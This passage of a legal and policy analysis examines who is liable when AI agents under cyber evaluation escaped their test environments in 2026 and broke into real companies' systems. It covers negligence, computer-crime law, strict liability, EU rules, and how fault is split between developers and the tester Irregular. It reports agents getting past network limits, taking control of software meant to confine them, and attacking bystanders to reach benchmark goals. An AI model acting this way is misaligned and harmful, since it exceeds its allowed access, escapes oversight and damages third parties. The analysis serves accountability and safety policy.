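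Courts sometimes make an exception where the parties have a special relationship, such as when a builder's delay keeps a known tenant from opening a restaurant. Bystanders to a test are usually strangers to the tester, so the exception will rarely help them.

The plaintiff also needs evidence held by the defendant. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from its own systems, but according to Weil it could not tell which model had attacked it. The first two organisations Anthropic contacted had not noticed an intrusion. A victim can't sue over an attack it doesn't know about, or sue a developer it can't identify, so many bystanders depend on the tester to tell them they have a claim.

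An American plaintiff can demand the defendant's logs, messages and test plans through discovery, but must first get past the defendant's attempts to have the case dismissed, and must then pay experts to interpret the logs. California's attorney general, who can issue subpoenas, alleges that OpenAI answered his with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. If the allegation is true, a small company would probably find it even harder to get such records.

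An old rule of evidence could help the owners by letting a court infer negligence if an accident would not normally happen without carelessness and the defendant controlled whatever caused it. An open connection in an environment that was supposed to be closed fits this rule quite well. But Irregular configured the environment and Anthropic ran its model there, so each could say the other was in control.

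### Employers answer for people, not software

An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose, trained and supervised them carefully. As Weil notes, OpenAI would have been liable if an employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise. But an AI agent is neither an employee nor a legal person, so it can't commit a wrong that an employer could be liable for.

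Weil considers what would happen if tort law, the law of civil wrongs, treated AI systems as having duties of their own. In his example, a nightclub is liable if a bouncer breaks a customer's arm by handling him too roughly at the door, but not if the bouncer leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents resembled the bouncer in the first case, because they used unlawful means to get the benchmark score that OpenAI had asked for, so OpenAI would probably be liable. Weil accepts that the rule would not cover a model pursuing some unintended goal of its own, even though such a model might be more dangerous.

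Under the existing rule, companies are still liable when their staff are careless. If OpenAI's on-call staff negligently let the June run continue and this contributed to the attack, OpenAI would be liable. The owner of a harmed system must still prove that someone at the company was at fault, though it need not be a senior manager.

### Suing under the computer crime laws

The CFAA is a criminal law, but section 1030(g) also lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue for compensation and an injunction. They must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. The case must involve one of five listed kinds of harm, and for most businesses the relevant one is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

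The Act defines loss to include the cost of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring data. The economic loss rule may exclude these same costs in negligence. Hugging Face should have little difficulty reaching the $5,000 minimum, but it must still prove a violation, so it faces the same problem with intentional access as a prosecutor. The lower civil standard of proof would help if the evidence of intention were weak, but not when everyone agrees that no human meant the agent to get out. Section 1030(g) also excludes claims for the negligent design of software, so a plaintiff can't simply present a carelessly built agent as a CFAA violation.

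California's computer crime law gives owners a somewhat better claim. It lets the owner of a computer recover the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything, and sets no minimum loss. But the owner, like a prosecutor, would have difficulty showing that someone at the company knew about the access.

### Product liability

American manufacturers are strictly liable for injuries their defective products cause. In California, injured bystanders can sue as well as buyers, so a driver hit by someone else's car with defective brakes can sue the manufacturer.

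But the rule applies to companies that sell or otherwise distribute a product. OpenAI did not sell its research prototype, but used it in its own laboratory. Its position is similar to that of a carmaker whose experimental car leaves the test track and injures someone, where the victim would normally have to prove negligence. Some courts also hesitate to treat software as a product, and purely economic loss is again usually excluded. The claim is stronger if a customer is using a model already on sale, but these incidents happened during tests.

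### Wild animals and dynamite

Strict liability would remove the need to prove breach. American courts already impose it for a few activities that remain dangerous even when people take care, such as blasting with explosives. The owner of a tiger that escapes and mauls a neighbour is liable even if the cage was strong.

Weil argues that frontier AI development belongs in the same category. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though the company had trained its models not to behave this way, written a specification that forbade it and restricted their network access. In his view, strict liability exists for substantial risks that remain despite reasonable precautions. His proposal would make whoever carries out the risky activity liable regardless of fault, although Hindustan Times describes it as assuming that any harm is always that party's fault.

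Keith Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (2026) relies on the closely related rule for ultrahazardous activities, which lawyers now usually call abnormally dangerous. Porcaro compares AI with dynamite and nuclear waste because models are getting better at breaking into systems and their guardrails are bound to be imperfect, which creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. Under this rule, judges and juries would no longer have to interpret the latest research to decide what a careful developer would have done. Porcaro would make the company hosting a model and the person using it jointly liable, so the victim could recover the whole sum from either.

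Courts often use the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of the law, to decide which activities qualify. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* lists six factors, which the table applies to cyber tests with reduced safeguards. This category is narrower than the one either author proposes.

| Factor | How well do these tests fit? |
|---|---|
| High degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings | Partly: harm is rare in any one run, but testers carry out thousands |
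| Harm is likely to be great | Not so far, though an agent in a hospital's network could do great harm |
| Reasonable care can't eliminate the risk | Poorly for an open connection, better for an escape through an unknown flaw |
| Not a matter of common usage | Well: only a small number of companies and institutes run them |
| Inappropriate to the place | Uncertain: the factor was written with land in mind |
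| Danger outweighs value to the community | Poorly: the results help developers decide on safeguards |

A court does not have to find every factor, but on this record it would probably refuse to impose strict liability. Porcaro's category of "advanced AI" would be even harder to call uncommon, because millions of people use such models every day. Weil's category of frontier AI development meets that factor more easily, since few companies do it. The later *Restatement (Third)* reduces the test to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

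The requirement of physical harm is a serious problem for both proposals. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage, not financial loss or data theft, though he thinks they could extend the doctrine. The animal cases have the same limit, including the rule on straying livestock, which is arguably a better comparison than tigers because it makes owners liable for animals that wander onto a neighbour's land. Extending any of these rules to copied data would be a major change, which a legislature is better placed than a judge to make.

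Bills in Rhode Island and New York take a more promising approach. As Weil describes them, a developer would be liable if its AI did something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it, provided that no user or intermediary had intended the conduct or been negligent about it. The developer would be liable even if it had been careful. This is closer to an employer's liability for its employees than to an owner's liability for a tiger. A court would ask whether a person would have to pay for doing what the agent did, and a person who broke into a company's servers often would.

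### Would strict liability do more harm than good?

One objection is that ordinary negligence law is enough. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a congressional committee in September that AI companies should be "liable for what they build and generate". *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026) describes the hacks as closer to foreseeable failures that reasonable controls would have prevented. A well-known federal decision from 1990 also supports the objection. After a railway tank car leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago, the court refused to hold the shipper strictly liable because carelessness had caused the leak, and negligence law could deal with that. The same reasoning fits the Irregular cases, where a basic check would have found the open connection.

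It fits Hugging Face less well, because careful containment can still fail through an unknown flaw. Strict liability would also affect decisions that courts rarely examine in negligence cases. A court may ask whether a tester checked its network, but it is unlikely to ask whether 5,000 runs would have been enough instead of 10,000. A tester that had to pay for every intrusion would have to consider the number of runs itself. And if Weil is right that fault is very difficult to prove, even careless testers could avoid paying under a negligence rule.

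The more worrying objection is that strict liability would discourage useful tests. A test can help everyone by revealing a dangerous ability before release, but the tester receives only part of that benefit and would have to pay for all the damage. Small research groups and non-profit testers might stop testing. Even large developers might be less willing to search old records for incidents. Anthropic found its victims through such a search, and making it pay for each incident it found would give the next company a reason not to look.

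The expected cost seems manageable for large developers. On the assumed figures above, it would be $0.85 million for 10,000 runs, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Strict liability would probably have a larger effect on how companies test, since they could avoid most of the cost by closing the connection. But if it applied only to testing, developers would have a reason to release untested models. Any such rule should therefore cover deployment too. A developer that skipped tests would then gain little, because it would have to pay for harm that the tests might have prevented.

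The concern about searching old records is harder to answer, though a legal duty to investigate and notify victims, with a serious penalty for concealment, would help. Small testers are also a problem, because a group with no money cannot pay compensation even if the law requires it. Weil raises the same issue for catastrophic harm, which could exceed even a large developer's assets. He suggests compulsory insurance, and punitive damages scaled to the uninsurable risk that a company took. Without such measures, a developer has little financial reason to prevent harm beyond what it could pay for.

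### European law

Two provisions of the EU's AI Act address who pays, though they may not settle the question. Article 57(12) keeps providers liable for damage to third parties from experiments in an "AI regulatory sandbox". Article 60(9) makes them liable for damage caused while they test in real-world conditions.

Both have a limited scope. A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a company develops or tests an AI system under a public authority's supervision and an agreed plan. A private cyber evaluation does not become part of such a programme just by running in a virtual machine or another technical sandbox that confines the agent. Article 60 covers certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or law enforcement, that companies test outside a regulatory sandbox. An evaluation of a general-purpose model's hacking ability would not normally qualify.

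Even where the articles apply, they leave liability to existing EU and national law. A company can't escape liability by taking part in an official experiment, but its victim gets no new claim and must still prove fault where national law requires it. Under Article 57(12), a participant that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is protected from administrative fines, but it must still compensate people it harms.

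Owners' chances of compensation therefore depend heavily on national law. German negligence law mainly protects specified interests such as health and property, and generally excludes purely economic loss. French law compensates such loss more readily. It also makes people liable without fault for damage done by things in their keeping, though it is uncertain whether an AI agent counts as one. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 that would have helped victims of AI obtain evidence and prove causation, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

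The new Product Liability Directive is less useful than it sounds. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person will not have to prove negligence, and courts will be able to order manufacturers to disclose evidence. In some cases, courts will also be able to presume that a product was defective or caused the damage.

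Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, so a company like Hugging Face has no claim of its own. The Directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, and it compensates for destroyed or corrupted data only if the data was not used professionally. A business that lost its customer database would have to rely on national law. Copying personal data without destroying or corrupting it would not count as data damage under the Directive.

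Claims involving an unreleased model are also difficult because a manufacturer can defend itself by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The Directive defines putting into service as a product's first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, so a claimant might argue that tests on European servers qualify. That argument would be difficult to make for a prototype tested in California. If the developer later sold the model in Europe, it could still argue that the version with reduced safeguards was never on the market. In any case, all the 2026 tests described here took place before the Directive's starting date.

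### Who has gone to court?

Hugging Face decided not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CNN that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the desire for long litigation against the largest AI developers, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). Instead, he asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing capacity to develop better cyber defences. He said the talks were going well but did not say whether OpenAI had agreed. The figure was a proposal for future work, not an estimate of Hugging Face's losses.

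TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* reports that Delangue also wanted OpenAI to release complete traces of what its models did. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of an interview on 2 August, he blamed mistakes by engineers and compared the agents to a dishwasher that floods the kitchen after someone puts in the wrong product. That comes close to describing negligence. He said companies should be accountable for their agents and called for mandatory disclosure of attacks by agents.

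His decision makes sense for his company, but it leaves the law unsettled. American litigants usually pay their own lawyers even when they win, so a business that lost a few hundred rows of data has even less reason to sue. If the victim with perhaps the best-documented claim accepts cooperation instead of suing, courts may not decide these questions until an agent does much more damage.

On 29 September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, which is not involved in the case, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. LASST did not own the computers, so it relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff challenge business practices that break other laws. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's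 claim that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

LASST must also show that it lost money or property itself. It says it diverted resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the attack, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim is plausible, but OpenAI will presumably reply that explaining AI risks is LASST's normal work. LASST wants an injunction, which would not compensate Hugging Face. An order against "knowingly" accessing other people's computers would do little to prevent accidents, so LASST's broader request to stop unfair practices matters more.

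Florida's attorney general asked a court on 28 September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* lists several other demands in the case, many about children and advertising. In November, advocacy groups including Public Citizen asked a court in San Francisco to stop five developers from developing and releasing new models. They argue that knowingly building systems with catastrophic risks is a public nuisance, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*.

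California's suit of 16 November comes closest to arguing that the testing was careless. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit calls OpenAI's testing environment "flawed and exploitable". The state also argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, a comparison much like the one in Hand's formula. According to IBTimes UK, the state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, return money or property obtained through unfair competition, and pay up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

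If a court treated each of the 80 reported losses of control as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000. A different way of counting could produce a much larger sum, particularly for misleading statements to many consumers. But civil penalties go to public authorities, and OpenAI did not take money from Hugging Face that a court could order it to return. Even if California wins, the owners of the affected systems may have to bring their own claims.

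## How is responsibility divided between a developer and an outside tester?

If a developer and an outside tester were both careless and their mistakes combined to cause a bystander's loss, the bystander can often make either company pay for all of it. The two companies then divide the cost according to their contract or their shares of the fault. In the Irregular cases, Irregular controlled the open connection and probably deserves the larger share of the blame. But Anthropic, the developer that has published the most about its own part, also missed several easy chances to prevent the intrusions.

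### Suing either company for the whole loss

Suppose a tester leaves a connection open, the developer doesn't check it, and the agent breaks into a shop's database. Nobody can match either mistake to a particular part of the damage, so the law treats each company as a cause of all of it. Each is then liable for the full amount, which lawyers call joint and several liability.

The rules vary by state. In California, each defendant is liable for all of an economic loss, such as the cost of rebuilding a server, but only for its own share of a non-economic loss, such as distress. A business's losses are nearly all economic, so it could usually collect everything from one defendant. The person whose information Claude Opus 4.6 read in January might claim mainly for distress and would then have to collect each company's share separately. In Texas, a defendant generally pays more than its own share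 only if it was more than half responsible.

Say the shop lost $2 million, and a jury put 60 per cent of the fault on the tester and 40 per cent on the developer. In California, the shop could collect the full $2 million from the developer. In Texas, it could collect only $800,000 from the developer and would have to pursue the tester for the rest, which could be difficult if the tester is small or foreign. Irregular is based in Tel Aviv, according to Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*.

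Plaintiffs have so far concentrated on developers. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the non-profits' November suit names five developers and no outside tester. But the suit challenges the development of the models, so there was little reason to name a tester.

### When the work itself is dangerous

A developer that hires an outside tester as an independent contractor is not normally liable for the tester's negligence, because the tester decides how to do the work. The developer is still liable if it was careless itself, for example by choosing an incompetent tester or giving it bad instructions.

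There is an exception for inherently dangerous work. In a 1934 English case, a firm hired photographers to take pictures inside a cinema, and the magnesium powder they burned for their flash set fire to the curtains. The Court of Appeal held the firm liable to the cinema's owners, even though the photographers had caused the fire, but allowed it to recover the money from the photographers. English courts have since narrowed the exception, but it remains important in the United States.

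American courts hold the hirer liable along with the contractor when the work carries a special risk that the hirer should recognise and the contractor neglects the special precautions it calls for. For example, a company that hires a contractor to dig a trench across a pavement is liable if the contractor fails to put up a barrier, but not if a workman drops a spade on somebody's foot. An injured bystander must still prove that the contractor was careless, so this isn't strict liability.

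Cyber tests with reduced safeguards fit the exception quite well. The special risk is that the agent will attack a stranger, the obvious precaution is isolation, and Irregular's environment was not isolated. In its August post, Anthropic called cyber evaluations "unusually likely" to produce this behaviour, since they encourage persistence and testers run them many thousands of times. Anthropic could reply that it wrote this with hindsight, and that the exception usually concerns physical harm, so a claim over copied data would be as difficult here as in ordinary negligence.

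The exception would matter most if a developer had handed over its model and left everything else to a competent tester. But Anthropic wrote the prompts and had the transcripts, so a bystander could sue it for its own carelessness.

### How the companies settle up afterwards

A defendant that has paid more than its share can seek contribution, which means recovering the excess from the other defendant. Indemnity is an obligation, created by a contract or imposed by a court, to cover some or all of another party's liability. In a 1978 case about a teenager injured in a motorcycle race, California's Supreme Court decided that defendants can recover from one another in proportion to fault. In the example above, a developer that had paid the shop $2 million could recover $1.2 million from the tester. A company that was not careless, and is liable only because the work it hired someone to do was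 dangerous, can usually recover everything it paid.

The contract may change these sums. If it capped the tester's liability to the developer at $500,000, the developer would end up bearing $1.5 million. The cap would not bind the shop, which never signed the contract.

An indemnity is also worth only what the company behind it can pay. Irregular raised $80 million, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, and Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported in September that it was seeking more. It could probably pay for break-ins like those disclosed so far, but it might not be able to cover the damage if an agent shut down a hospital chain.

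Irregular's contracts with the developers are not public. A sensible contract would make each company responsible for what it controls. The tester would indemnify the developer for harm caused by an open connection, and the developer would indemnify the tester if it had hidden its model's tendency to attack the test environment.

### Who could have prevented each failure?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that accident law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Courts dividing fault don't follow that rule exactly, but it is useful for examining the Irregular cases. The table uses Anthropic's runs because the other developers have disclosed too little about their prompts and reviews.

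| Failure | Who could have prevented it most cheaply? | How? |
|---|---|---|
| The fictional company's name matched a real domain | Irregular | Check the name again before each round of tests |
| The environment was connected to the internet | Irregular, with Anthropic as a second check | Try to reach an outside address before starting |
| The prompt wrongly said there was no connection and set no limits | Anthropic | List what the agent may and may not touch |
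| Nobody noticed the agent leaving | Irregular for network logs, Anthropic for transcripts | Raise an automatic alert for unexpected outside connections |
| The intrusions went undiscovered for months | Anthropic | Search the transcripts after each round of tests |

A fictional name that was free at first can later match a real domain, so Irregular now recommends checking again before each run. Irregular could also have used an address ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve so that no public website can have it. That would not have fully solved the problem. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that in two of Google's cases, the model searched online for the fictional company's name and found passwords belonging to other companies.

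On 3 November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave the clearest explanation so far of the open connection. He told a Bloomberg event that the "isolation guards" had not been set up as intended, and blamed human error and time pressure. This suggests that the error came first and led to the misunderstanding with Anthropic. He also called the fix "actually very straightforward". That may reassure customers, but it would not help a defendant in a negligence case, because failing to take an easy precaution is harder to excuse.

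Time pressure is also a weak excuse. It might explain a mistake in one rushed evaluation, but SecurityWeek names Irregular as the builder of the environment in the January incident too, so the problem lasted much longer than a two- or three-day job. If the developers' release dates caused the rush, the developers share responsibility for it, but Irregular still chose to accept the deadlines.

Anthropic could easily have improved the prompts. None of the four named the systems in scope or limited where Claude could look for the flag. Anthropic now tells its partners to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims ("You do not have internet access"). This is good advice, because an agent that discovers the claim is false has no rule to follow. Anthropic's own reruns support it, since a direct instruction stopped Opus 4.7 every time.

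Responsibility for the missed logs is more evenly shared. Irregular argues that an attacking agent produces logs full of suspicious behaviour, which is a fair point about transcripts but less persuasive for network traffic. In a closed environment, almost any connection to an outside address, apart from the one to the model itself, is a warning sign. According to Anthropic, the affected runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so there was also time to act. The company admits that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards, and that its wider security programme had overlooked third-party evaluations "above all".

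Of its failures, Anthropic has the least excuse for discovering the incidents late. It found three within a day once it searched its records, and no bystander could have searched those records.

A court that weighed all this could reasonably assign Irregular more of the responsibility for the break-ins, because closing the connection would have prevented them. Anthropic's share would still be substantial.

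### How the companies described their own part

In its July post, Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" and missed checks on both sides, but said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It called this consistent with a blameless post-mortem, in which engineers look for what in a system led to a mistake, not for someone to punish.

Some press accounts were less even-handed. CyberScoop's *Anthropic says its AI accidentally hacked three companies during safety tests* attributed the open connection to a set-up error at the partner's end, and Engadget wrote that Anthropic had "laid the blame at Irregular's feet", which isn't a fair summary of the July post.

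By the end of August, Anthropic was more specific about its own part and admitted that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense". But it also said that its internal security had not contributed to the incidents, because they happened in a third party's environment. That claim is true only in a narrow sense, since checking suppliers is part of a company's security.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, attributed the incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular, and Engadget reports nothing from him about what Meta itself could have checked. Google responded similarly. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said Google had worked with its partner "on the changes they've now made to their testing processes", as quoted in Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*.

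In August, Irregular blamed human oversight for the matching name but did not say who had left the connection open. Lahav's explanation in November was more direct, though he has still disclosed few technical details.

None of these statements settles who is legally responsible. Anthropic's promise to act "as if the responsibility were ours alone" is about repairs, so the company could still argue in court that Irregular should pay. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use later repairs as proof of negligence, because that could discourage companies from making them. A company's published explanation of what went wrong has less protection, so a plaintiff could probably quote Anthropic's admission about the single layer of defence. Meta has said very little that a plaintiff could quote.

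### What penetration testers agree beforehand

Penetration testers settle most of these matters before they test a client's network. The client authorises the test in writing and defines its scope, usually as a list of addresses, buildings or applications. The two sides then agree on rules of engagement. NIST's 2008 guide to security testing describes these rules as giving testers authority to carry out defined activities without further permission. The rules typically cover the permitted methods and hours, how to handle any data the testers find, and whom to call in an emergency.

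They also set conditions for stopping the test, which might include a server crash or signs that a real intruder is already inside. The contract deals with liability, and clients often require the tester to carry professional insurance.

The *Penetration Testing Execution Standard*, a guide written by practitioners, adds that testers should confirm the client owns the targets. A client may mistype an address or list a server that belongs to its hosting company. Irregular faced a similar risk when it invented a company name, and checking who owned the matching domain would have revealed the problem.

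The developers have begun to adopt this approach. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to certain practices. Before a test, the tester should let the model try to escape the sandbox under close human supervision, and confirm that the challenge can be solved. During the test, a monitor that has been given the scope should alert a human and end the exercise if the agent exceeds it. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees with testers on scope, isolation, password handling, stop conditions and incident notices.

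Neither company mentioned insurance or said who would compensate a bystander. Their contracts may cover this, but the omission is notable because their lists are otherwise detailed.

### The arrests in Iowa

Written permission is useful only if it comes from somebody entitled to give it. In September 2019, Iowa's state court administration hired Coalfire, a security company, to test several buildings. Two of its employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the Dallas County courthouse at night, set off the alarm and waited for the police. They showed the deputies who arrived a letter of authorisation, and the deputies called the officials it named.

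The county sheriff arrested the men anyway, because the courthouse belonged to the county and he believed the state could not authorise anyone to break into it. The state's officials then said they had not expected a forced entry, and the paperwork was unclear about what the men could do at night. The men spent the night in jail and faced felony burglary charges, which prosecutors reduced to trespass and then dropped in January 2020. DeMercurio and Wynn sued, and in January 2026 the county agreed to pay them $600,000.

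The dispute lasted more than six years, although a call to the county before the test might have prevented it. The employees suffered most from it, even though their company and its client had drawn up the documents.

In an AI test, the developer and the tester are in the same position as the state and Coalfire, because neither has authority over a bystander's server. The bystander is also worse off than the sheriff, who had two people in front of him and a letter with phone numbers, while the companies in the Irregular cases had no one to call about the intruder.

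### The rule for clinical trials

In the United States, the company that starts a clinical drug trial, called the sponsor, often hires a contract research organisation to run much of it. Under a federal regulation, 21 CFR 312.52, the sponsor may transfer any or all of its regulatory duties to the contractor, but only in writing. If it transfers only some of them, the document must describe each duty transferred, and any duty left out stays with the sponsor.

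A sponsor could transfer the duty to monitor a clinical trial to a contractor but keep the duty to report serious side effects. A contractor that accepts a duty must follow the same rules as the sponsor, and the regulator can act against it in the same way. If the document transferring the duties left one out, neither company could claim that this duty had belonged to the other.

A similar rule would have been useful in the Irregular cases. Suppose the law had required someone to confirm before each run that the environment had no route to the internet. That duty would have been Anthropic's unless the contract transferred it to Irregular, which would then have had to do the check or answer to a regulator. Either way, someone would have had to ask whether the machines were connected, and asking that alone might have prevented the misunderstanding.

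The same would apply to reading the logs and telling victims. The rule would have helped less with the matching name unless the listed duties included checking names, and even then a mistaken check would have left the connection open.

The bigger difficulty is that 312.52 depends on a long list of duties elsewhere in the drug regulations, and American law has no such list for AI tests. The rule also determines whom the regulator can pursue, not who compensates an injured person. Copying it exactly would let a developer transfer all its duties to a small tester with little money. A better version for AI would always leave the developer with some duties, including making sure that victims are told, because the developer chooses the model and its safeguards.

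### One tester for four competitors

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google compete with one another but used the same tester, Irregular. A firm that tests several companies' models learns more about how agents behave than it could from one customer, and it can run the same scenario on each model. It can also quickly tell other customers about a fault. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about OpenAI's own incident.

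But the customers also shared the fault, and no developer that relied on Irregular's set-up had an independent check on it. A second tester might have made different mistakes, so four developers would at least have been less likely to have the same problem. Using two testers costs more, but the extra cost seems reasonable for the most dangerous tests.

Commercial dependence is harder to measure. Sequoia, one of Irregular's investors, wrote that working inside the leading laboratories gives Irregular "unprecedented access", according to Bloomberg. A firm whose business depends on that access has a reason to avoid embarrassing a customer and to accept a 48-hour deadline even if it would prefer two weeks. There is no public evidence that Irregular softened any result for this reason.

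An outside tester that refuses payment depends less on developers, but it still needs resources that they could withdraw. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR takes no compensation for its evaluations, but that developers give it access to their models and tokens to run the evaluations.

Customers may also control what the tester can publish. Irregular timed its August post around its customers' statements, and Google decided that its three break-ins did not need a public announcement. Engadget reports that Google's reason was that the companies had not been harmed, while ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google thought its safety checks had worked.

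METR's agreements with Anthropic are evidence that a developer can give up some of this control. On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under older terms that let Anthropic redact or veto the review. Anthropic did neither, although METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented. Under newer terms announced five days earlier, six METR employees have access close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions for matters such as customer data.

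Even limited redactions can matter. According to NDTV, redactions restricted how METR could present its more detailed estimates in its separate November report on the pace of Anthropic's research. Still, the newer terms are clearly better than a veto.

A commercial tester could reasonably accept more secrecy about an unreleased model than METR does, but that secrecy need not prevent it from warning a victim. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to ask whether their contracts require notice when an incident in a supplier's environment reaches their own systems. Bystanders have no such contract, so the agreement between the developer and the tester should let either of them warn a bystander immediately, without the other's consent.

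## What are regulators and government testers answerable for?

American law probably did not require OpenAI or Anthropic to tell any regulator about the break-ins of 2026. EU law requires more, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break it. But as of early December, no authority appears to have punished a developer or a tester for these incidents. The tester in one case was a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A bystander could sue the British state for carelessness much as they could sue a company, but recovering money from the US government would be harder.

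### What American regulators could learn

California, New York and Illinois require developers to report only "critical safety incidents". *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries, $1 billion in damage, or deception that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The text of California's law is slightly broader, because it also covers a single death or bodily injury caused by a developer losing control of a model. Developers there must report an incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's law, which did not yet apply in 2026, will allow 72 hours.

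The attack on Hugging Face was serious but probably fell below all of these thresholds. It killed and injured nobody, and there is no evidence of losses near $1 billion. Even the $100 million in computing capacity that Hugging Face requested for future work is a tenth of that.

It is less clear whether the episode counts as deception under California's law. The model must deceive its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law excludes tests designed to bring out such deception, but OpenAI could not easily rely on that exclusion because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. OpenAI's agents turned a package store into a message board and took control of software that was supposed to confine them. But breaking through a barrier is not obviously deception, and OpenAI could deny that the episode made a catastrophe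 materially more likely.

The developer makes this judgement first, and a regulator can't dispute it without hearing of the incident. According to *Media Monitor*, OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May, and OpenAI disclosed neither case until outside researchers found it. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Perhaps none of those cases met a state threshold.

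In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) distinguish harm events from near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. The state laws do not cover most near misses, or real harm that is too small to be a catastrophe, such as a break-in at one company.

Federal authorities have since tried to fill the gap. In October, President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force announced that companies across the industry must immediately report and remedy incidents, Maria Curi of Axios reported. She names no statute behind the mandate, which would be hard to enforce without one. On 16 October, three federal agencies, including NIST, published practices that define a "control incident" as a significant action in which a highly capable agent breaches its limits without being told to by an operator or attacker. That definition fits the 2026 cases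 well, but the practices are voluntary, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*.

### What the European Commission can demand

Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It sets no minimum number of victims or financial loss. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for its signatories to file a first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

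| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

OpenAI, a signatory, learned on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had until 25 July to report it to the AI Office. It published its first account on 21 July but does not appear to have said whether it also filed a report. The five-day rule is much stricter than California's, but under both rules the deadline starts only once someone discovers the incident. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed until August, so the five-day period would not have started for seven months.

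Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand any information it needs to assess whether a provider has complied, without waiting for a catastrophe. It can test the model or appoint experts to do so, and order the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, for negligent as well as intentional breaches. For a company with sales of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

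These powers cover only providers, so the Commission could not use them to fine an outside tester such as Irregular. They also began in August, after the attacks. The duties already applied when the attacks happened, but OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Commission can't fine them for anything they did before August.

### What the authorities have done

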